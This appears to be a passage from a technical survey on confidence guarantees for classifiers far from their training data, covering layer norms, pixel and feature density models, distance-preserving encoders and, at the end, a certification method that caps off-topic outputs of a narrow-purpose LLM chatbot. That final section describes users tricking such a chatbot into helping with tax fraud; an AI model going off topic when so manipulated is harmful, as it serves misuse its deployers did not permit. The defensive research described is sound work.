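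Without a layer norm, this kernel grows without limit as the input grows, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that some finite training set makes the average output unbounded. With at least one layer norm anywhere in the network, the kernel between an input and itself never exceeds a constant. If the layer norm directly follows the first layer, the kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs after a constant coordinate is added to each, so it barely distinguishes inputs far out on the same ray.

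For |𝒟| training examples with labels y, the printed bound on the average output is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\max|y|}{\lambda_{\min}}}\;|\mathcal{D}|$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. This formula is wrong for large labels. With a single training example, labelled 4, in a network whose first layer feeds a layer norm, C and $\lambda_{\min}$ are equal and the bound is 2. But the trained network reproduces the label, so its output there is 4. The step that bounds the length of the label vector puts max|y| under the square root, where its square belongs. A correct version is

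$$\max|y|\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,|\mathcal{D}|}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

which gives 4 in this case. The main claim, that the output stays bounded, survives.

The bound would be useless as a limit on confidence. For 50,000 examples with labels of size 1 and a ratio $C/\lambda_{\min}$ of 100, it is about 2,236, while a logit gap of 10 already gives near certainty. The theorem also doesn't cover cross-entropy. When a network can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy training keeps raising the logits because there are no finite labels for them to converge to.

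Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on the training process. Even with a layer norm, some weights that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs. This doesn't conflict with the cancellation of α, since for any one choice of weights the output still has a limit along each ray.

The layer-norm experiments are all regressions, so they don't measure confidence. On three one-dimensional curves, networks without a layer norm continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while networks with one levelled off. In a protein task, networks were trained on molecules with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The share of variance explained on the larger molecules was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without. On the smaller molecules, it was 0.60 with a layer norm and 0.58 without. Other networks were trained to estimate age from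 photographs of people in four ethnic categories and tested on a fifth, where every version with a layer norm did better than the one without.

Ziomek and colleagues say that stable extrapolation need not be correct. For proteins, levelling off happened to be a better guess than continuing the trend. Stability also doesn't guarantee low confidence, because a classifier that levels off at 99% confidence is stable too.

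### What this means for current networks

The ReLU theorem's limit of 1 doesn't apply to a classifier if every path from input to output passes through a layer norm. Vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, usually have a layer norm just before the output layer. Their confidence far out along a ray settles at some value below 1 that depends on the direction. Scaling an input up further hardly changes the output, so you can't tell from the confidence that the input is a thousand times too large.

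The position of the layer norm matters when a network has skip connections, which add a layer's input back in a few layers later. If the layer norms sit only on the side branches, the skip connections carry the growing signal to the output, and the logits can still grow. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in residual networks, doesn't prevent this either. At test time it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, which is a linear operation, so the ReLU theorem still holds. The residual networks in Hein and colleagues' scaling experiment are an example.

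A layer norm is therefore no replacement for CCU or ProoD, but it does remove one objection to relying on training alone. Without it, the logits can keep growing with distance from the data and eventually override the effect of outlier exposure. Whether predictions far from the data end up close to uniform still depends on which directions the outliers cover.

### The drift toward a constant

The theorems about standard networks concern inputs that go to infinity. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder effect at ordinary distances. As Ziomek and colleagues summarise it, trained networks with very high-dimensional inputs tend to extrapolate toward the constant prediction that minimises the training loss. This also happened in networks with a layer norm.

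For cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, this prediction is uniform, so a drift toward it would lower confidence to 0.1, as the guarantees are meant to do. If 90% of the training data are in one class, the same drift leads to a confidence of 0.9.

The mean confidences Hein and colleagues measured for plainly trained networks only partly fit this pattern. Their handwritten-digits network had a mean confidence of 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on clothing, 0.49 on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.46 on smoothed noise. Confidence fell as the pictures became less like digits, but even on noise it was more than four times the uniform value. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.74 on classrooms, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on smoothed noise, so confidence was highest on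 the inputs least like its training images. Their CIFAR-100 network was also more confident on smoothed noise than on any of the four OOD photo collections.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest how the drift could be consistent with the theorems. In very high dimensions, a ReLU network's kernel, and therefore its prediction, is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, and most inputs outside the training data may be of that size. Ziomek and colleagues add that their example of a network whose output explodes needs training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, while most pairs of high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular.

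That second point is true of random directions but not of raw images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the cosine of the angle between two images can't be negative. If pixels vary independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25, the cosine is about 0.8. Developers often subtract the average image first, which brings the cosine close to zero, so the argument depends on that step.

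The same network can show the drift and satisfy the ReLU theorem, since its confidence can fall at moderate distances from the training data and rise again further out. But a drift observed on test sets doesn't guarantee the same behavior for any particular input.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "distance" means a proven distance beyond which confidence stays within a chosen margin of the limit.

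| Method | Limit far from the data | Distance stated | Outlier data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 1 in almost every direction | No | None | None |
| Open-set scores built from bumps | 0 for every class, which means "unknown" | Yes, set by the threshold | None | Comparing each input with stored examples |
| Radial-basis-function network | 1/M, if the logits have no constant terms | Yes | None | One bump per training example |
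| Bayesian last layer | A constant below 1 (proved for two classes) | No | Noise, to set the prior variance | 23 seconds to fit on CIFAR-10 |
| Infinite features | 1/M in every direction | No | Optional noise for tuning | One extra pass on top of a Bayesian network |
| Layer norm | A value below 1 that depends on the direction | No | None | Almost none |
| CCU | 1/M | Yes, once the formula includes the missing √2 | A large image collection | Two mixtures with 307,300 numbers each |
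| ProoD | 1/M, where the last hidden layer keeps growing | No | A large image collection | About 16 hours of extra training on CIFAR |

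## Would a stronger density model, or one over learned features, extend the guarantee?

Neither a stronger density model nor one over learned features extends CCU's distance guarantee to photographs unlike the training data. Strong generative models of pixels often assign such photographs a higher density than images like those they were trained on. A density over a network's internal features provably falls to zero along almost every ray to infinity, but an input far from the training data in pixel space can still have the features of a training image. For text, a small language model can cap the probability of each off-topic answer, although this guarantee covers outputs rather than inputs.

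### Generative models of pixels

Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures over better image models because they could control the mixtures' density far from the data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested three kinds of these better models. Their main example is Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that turns an image into Gaussian noise. The image's exact density under the model can be computed by tracking how much each step stretches or squeezes the space.

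The table shows the average number of bits per dimension for two Glow models. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing pictures | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives a house number a density about $10^{994}$ times higher than it gives a CIFAR-10 test image. The other two kinds of model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave higher densities to the house numbers. Averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

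Using this flow as CCU's in-distribution model would remove the protection on house numbers, where a developer wants it. Suppose the out-distribution is uniform over the 256 levels of each pixel value, which corresponds to 8 bits per dimension. The average ratio of in-distribution to out-distribution density for a house number is then about $2^{17237}$, so the weight on the network's prediction is almost exactly 1.

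Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have nearly the same average, but the house numbers vary less around it. In the red channel, the pixel variances add up to 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. A density that peaks at the average is higher for images that stay closer to it. Under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 3,072 dimensions, images with a standard deviation of 0.9 have an average log density 292 higher than images with a standard deviation of 1, a factor of about $10^{127}$ in density.

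CCU's mixtures have this problem too, so they offer no protection on a blurred average image. The flow also gave its highest densities to single-colour images, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The explanation relies on a rough second-order approximation and on flows that stretch the space equally everywhere. But it predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its density, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this.

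### A density depends on the coordinates

Better training might fix these models, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density would not settle which inputs are anomalous. Their reason is that a density changes with the way the data are written down. If an invertible function f rewrites each input, the new density is the old one divided by the factor by which f stretches the space there:

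$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Squaring x, or raising it to the fourth power, loses no information, but it changes which points have low density.

| Point | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

In the first column 0.1 is the unusual point, in the second no point stands out, and in the third 0.9 is the unusual point. Le Lan and Dinh show that under weak conditions an invertible map can make any distribution uniform in any number of dimensions. They also construct maps that change only one coordinate and give every point whatever density one chooses. They propose that, with unlimited data, a method's result for an input should not depend on such a change of coordinates. Density thresholds violate this principle.

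A developer could reply that nobody picks coordinates at random, and that pixels are a sensible choice. Le Lan and Dinh would accept this as long as the developer states the assumption. They dispute the belief that a density defines anomalies without any prior knowledge.

A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same stretching factor, which cancels. If the out-distribution in the example is uniform in x, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8 in all three columns. CCU's density ratio and the score of ProoD's discriminator are therefore the same in any coordinates, apart from estimation error. But both require the developer to choose an out-distribution, and that choice supplies the prior knowledge.

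Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by in-distribution density gives the best possible AUC if the foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. They suspect that a change of coordinates can always make the foreign inputs uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's construction gives such a change under its conditions, but finding it requires knowing the distribution of the foreign inputs. In the new coordinates, the in-distribution density equals the ratio of in-distribution density to foreign density.

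### A diffusion density over features

Järve and colleagues suspected that pixels were the problem, so they fitted a density to a network's features instead. Features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the network uses to choose a class. They took trained ResNet-18 classifiers and trained a diffusion model on the features of the training images. Running the model from a feature vector to pure noise gives the vector's log density, exact up to numerical error. They also scored each input by the density of the noise vector that its features become.

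The table gives AUCs in percent on the OpenOOD benchmark, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The nearest-neighbour method scores an input by its distance to training features.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 87.3, 91.7 | 76.2, 79.4 | 52.2, 63.8 |
| Density of the resulting noise | 89.4, 92.5 | 75.9, 78.1 | 59.1, 71.1 |
| Single Gaussian on the features | 69.2, 75.4 | 70.5, 67.2 | 70.9, 77.2 |
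| Nearest neighbours | 90.6, 93.0 | 80.2, 82.4 | 81.6, 93.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities do about as well as the best methods. On ImageNet-200, which has more classes, the exact density is barely better than guessing on the near group, and a single Gaussian beats it. Järve and colleagues attribute the ImageNet-200 result to limited model capacity and suspect overfitting on CIFAR-100, where test images got visibly lower densities than training images. Their conclusion that densities over features are competitive holds for CIFAR-10 but only partly for CIFAR-100.

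Better AUCs would not provide a guarantee. The diffusion model is itself a neural network trained only near the training features, and a certificate would need a bound on its density elsewhere, which Järve and colleagues do not prove.

### How a feature density lowers confidence

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, do prove that the density vanishes. Their classifier has three parts. An encoder maps the input x to a short feature vector z, a linear layer turns z into class probabilities, and a normalizing flow gives the density of z. The density, multiplied by a constant, is the evidence n(x). The evidence acts like a number of observations that support the prediction, and the final output combines them with $n_0$ imaginary observations from a prior:

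$$p(y|x) = \frac{n(x)\,p_{net}(y|x) + n_0\,p_{prior}(y)}{n(x)+n_0}$$

If the prior gives every class 1/M, this is the CCU formula, with n(x) in place of the density ratio and $n_0$ in place of λ. The out-distribution is then constant over the feature space, so training needs no outliers, but this assumes that foreign inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in that space.

The theorem concerns a ReLU encoder, which computes Vx + a on each of finitely many regions. It assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent in each region and that the density has bounded derivatives. For almost every x, the density at the features of δx then goes to 0 as δ grows, so with a uniform prior every class probability goes to 1/M. The argument takes three steps:

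1. As in the ReLU theorem, the ray ends up in one region, where the features are δVx + a.
2. Unless Vx = 0, the features themselves move off to infinity. The inputs with Vx = 0 have zero volume.
3. A density with bounded derivatives must vanish at infinity. If it kept returning to some height h, each return would bring a small ball of features with at least a fixed amount of probability. Infinitely many such balls would add up to more than 1.

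Step 2 needs only one non-zero entry in V, so the condition on the rows is stricter than necessary. But the theorem fails if the encoder is constant in an outer region. Charpentier and colleagues consider this unlikely for trained networks, but it happened in the outer regions of GOOD, the certified classifier from the ProoD experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover an encoder that ends in a layer norm, because its features stay bounded and the density along a ray can settle at a high value.

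Density-Softmax multiplies the logits by a feature density before applying the softmax. In the one-dimensional example, where the logits are x and −x, a bell curve of width 1 with a peak of 1 gives a confidence of 0.77 at x = 1 and 0.50001 at x = 5. This method works only if the density falls faster than the logits grow, which any bell curve does. The weighted average doesn't have this requirement, because a softmax output cannot exceed 1.

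A distance guarantee is just as easy to get in feature space. The distance between two inputs' features obeys the triangle inequality, so a developer could fit CCU's two Gaussian mixtures to features and the corrected theorem would still hold unchanged. It would then cap confidence for every input whose features are far enough from all training features.

### A foreign input with familiar features

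The developer wants low confidence on inputs far from the training data. A guarantee over learned features provides this only if those inputs also have features far from those of the training data.

Suppose the inputs in the one-dimensional example have a second coordinate, x₂, and the training points lie on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The label still depends only on the sign of x₁, so suppose the encoder outputs z = x₁. Let the evidence be $100\,e^{-z^2/2}$ times the prior's.

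| Input | Distance from the training data | Feature z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0.5002 |
| (1, 1000) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (5, 5000) | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5002 |

The input (1, 1000) is a thousand units from anything in the training set, yet it gets the same confidence as a training point. The theorem still holds, and confidence has fallen by the last row, which lies on the same ray from the origin. Between them, at (2, 2000), confidence is 0.95, higher than anywhere in the training data. Confidence never falls along the line where the first number stays at 1, which does not start at the origin.

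Li and colleagues found a similar problem with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since the training task never required telling the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance in feature space separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 53.7%, which is close to guessing. Even a well-fitted density model over these features would have little information for distinguishing dogs from the training classes.

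### Constraints that preserve distance

One remedy is to train the encoder so that distant inputs keep distant features. Suppose that for some constant c > 0 and all inputs x and x′,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \ge c\,\|x-x'\|$$

Suppose the distance between the features of any two inputs is at least c > 0 times the distance between the inputs. A guarantee of low confidence beyond a distance ρ from the training features would then also guarantee low confidence for every input more than ρ/c from the training data.

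Residual networks can satisfy the inequality. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most L times as much as its input, with L below 1, then by the triangle inequality the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − L. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest stretching factor, is a common way to keep L small. With L = 0.5 and ten blocks, c is 1/1,024, so the guarantee could start about a thousand times farther out in pixels than in features.

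The inequality also cannot hold when there are fewer features than input numbers. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a space of lower dimension than the one containing the sphere sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. So if an encoder turns a photograph's 3,072 numbers into 512 features, then at any distance, however large, from any training image, two inputs on opposite sides of the image have exactly the same features. Layers that shrink the representation, such as pooling, therefore break the guarantee.

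An upper bound on how much features change with the input is easier to satisfy than a lower bound. If features change by at most K times as much as the input, a small change to a picture can move its features only a small distance. A developer could use this to compute a ball certificate around a foreign picture whose features already lie far from the training features.

Several methods that fit densities to features use spectral normalisation. Järve and colleagues left it out because it can improve detection by changing the features, which makes the density model look better than it is. Even if spectral normalisation made an encoder preserve every distance, these would be pixel distances, by which an all-white picture is farther from the training data than noise is. The problem of choosing a suitable distance would remain unsolved, as it was in CCU.

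### How far apart the features must lie

Suppose in-distribution features follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and out-of-distribution features follow the same distribution with its mean shifted by a distance δ. If the direction of the shift is known, the best possible detector using these features considers only their position along that direction, and its AUC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

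A density fitted only to the in-distribution features has no information about the direction in which the features move. It ranks inputs by their distance from the centre, and random variation in all the other directions hides the move. The table compares the two for 512 features, the number in a ResNet-18's last hidden layer.

| Distance δ between the centres, in widths | AUC, direction known | AUC, distance from the centre only |
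|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 70.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97.8% |

In this model, the dogs' AUC of 53.7% corresponds to a move of about two widths. A detector given the direction of the move would reach an AUC of about 93%, so a poor Mahalanobis result alone does not prove that the features overlap.

Li and colleagues separate the two causes with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and foreign features. On features from four ImageNet networks, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups in the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But the oracle made these errors even with labelled foreign examples to train on, which no real detector has.

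### The wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, whereas feature-based methods measure whether its features are unusual and confidence-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. A classifier of cats and dogs gives low confidence to an ambiguous picture of either animal, which is still in-distribution, but may give high confidence to an aeroplane that shares enough features with one of the classes. They argue that larger models, Bayesian averaging and outlier exposure don't remove this mismatch.

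This applies to all the constructions over features and to CCU when a developer uses its confidence as a detector. It applies less to the density ratio inside CCU and ProoD. If the model of the ratio is good and foreign inputs resemble the training outliers, the ratio measures exactly what Li and colleagues want. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the results on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 show that the methods are far from meeting them.

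Features should help if they come from a network that was not trained only on the classifier's own classes. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) use a separate network to embed each image as a feature vector. They accept a classifier's prediction only if enough ImageNet training images lie within a certain distance of the input's embedding. They tuned the distance and the required number of images on part of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and tested on the rest.

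The measure is the gain in accuracy when the filter rejects the least familiar images, averaged over rejection rates. A value of 1 means that every accepted prediction is correct. For a vision transformer with 69.6% accuracy on the test images, the gain was 0.449 with embeddings from DINO-V2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. With MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels, it was 0.194. Combining several embedding networks gave 0.361, less than DINO-V2 alone.

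The choice of embedding therefore matters a great deal. But the test images all show ImageNet classes, so the result concerns ordinary mistakes on familiar subjects, not unfamiliar ones. The method also measures distance by the angle between embeddings, which ignores their length. As an input moves outward along a ray, the direction of its embedding can settle near that of a training image, so the method cannot guarantee low confidence in the limit.

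### Capping what a language model writes

Densities over pixels and features fail mostly because an attacker, or chance, determines the input they are evaluated on. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this for text by applying the second model to the output. They consider a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as health advice, that users can trick into helping with tax fraud.

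They pair a general language model L with a much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted subject. L writes a response y to the prompt x, and the system compares two probabilities: the one L gave the response, and the one G gives the same text without seeing the prompt. It returns the response only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where N is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words) and k is a threshold the developer chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

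The system, M, can return y only if the condition holds, which means L(y|x) is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Each of the T attempts adds at most this much probability, so for every prompt

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

Suppose T = 1, k = 5, and an off-topic response has 20 tokens to which G gives an average probability of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. The cap is then $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. For an on-topic response of the same length with an average of $2^{-3}$ per token, the cap is above 1, so it has no effect. An attacker's prompt can't raise the cap, because G doesn't take the prompt as input. To get a rejected response accepted, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes L less likely to generate it.

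Text is discrete, so encoding it differently leaves each string's probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh's objection, that an image's density depends on the coordinates used, therefore does not apply to text.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a cap below $10^{-10}$. They computed these caps for a sample of off-topic texts, since nobody can list them all. The next table shows how the method affects accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question test. A question counts as correct only if L answers it correctly and the system would also accept the full correct answer.

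| Highest cap on any sampled off-topic text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The developer also has to train G and run it on every response. In the medical test, G was small, with 184 million parameters to L's 8 billion.

The certificate is weaker than it may look, because it caps the probability of each text separately. There are so many ways to word an off-topic answer that a model could give each one a probability below $10^{-10}$ and still go off topic every time. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute a bound on the total probability, yet they suggest a cap of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that gets 10 requests a second and can tolerate one response from an off-topic set a year. Over about 315 million requests a year, that cap allows any single text about once every three years, but it allows up to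 315 responses a year from a set of 1,000 texts.

If the system accepted only responses with a log ratio of at most K, whatever their length, the total probability of an off-topic response would be at most $2^K T$ times the probability that G goes off topic by itself. Emde and colleagues scale the threshold with length because the log ratio grows with every token, so a fixed K would reject most long answers, including on-topic ones.

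The guarantee also differs in kind from low confidence on an input, because the system does not judge whether a prompt is unfamiliar. If a user asked a tax chatbot how often to shower, it might reply "Once a year", and G would let the reply through because it is an ordinary sentence about tax returns.
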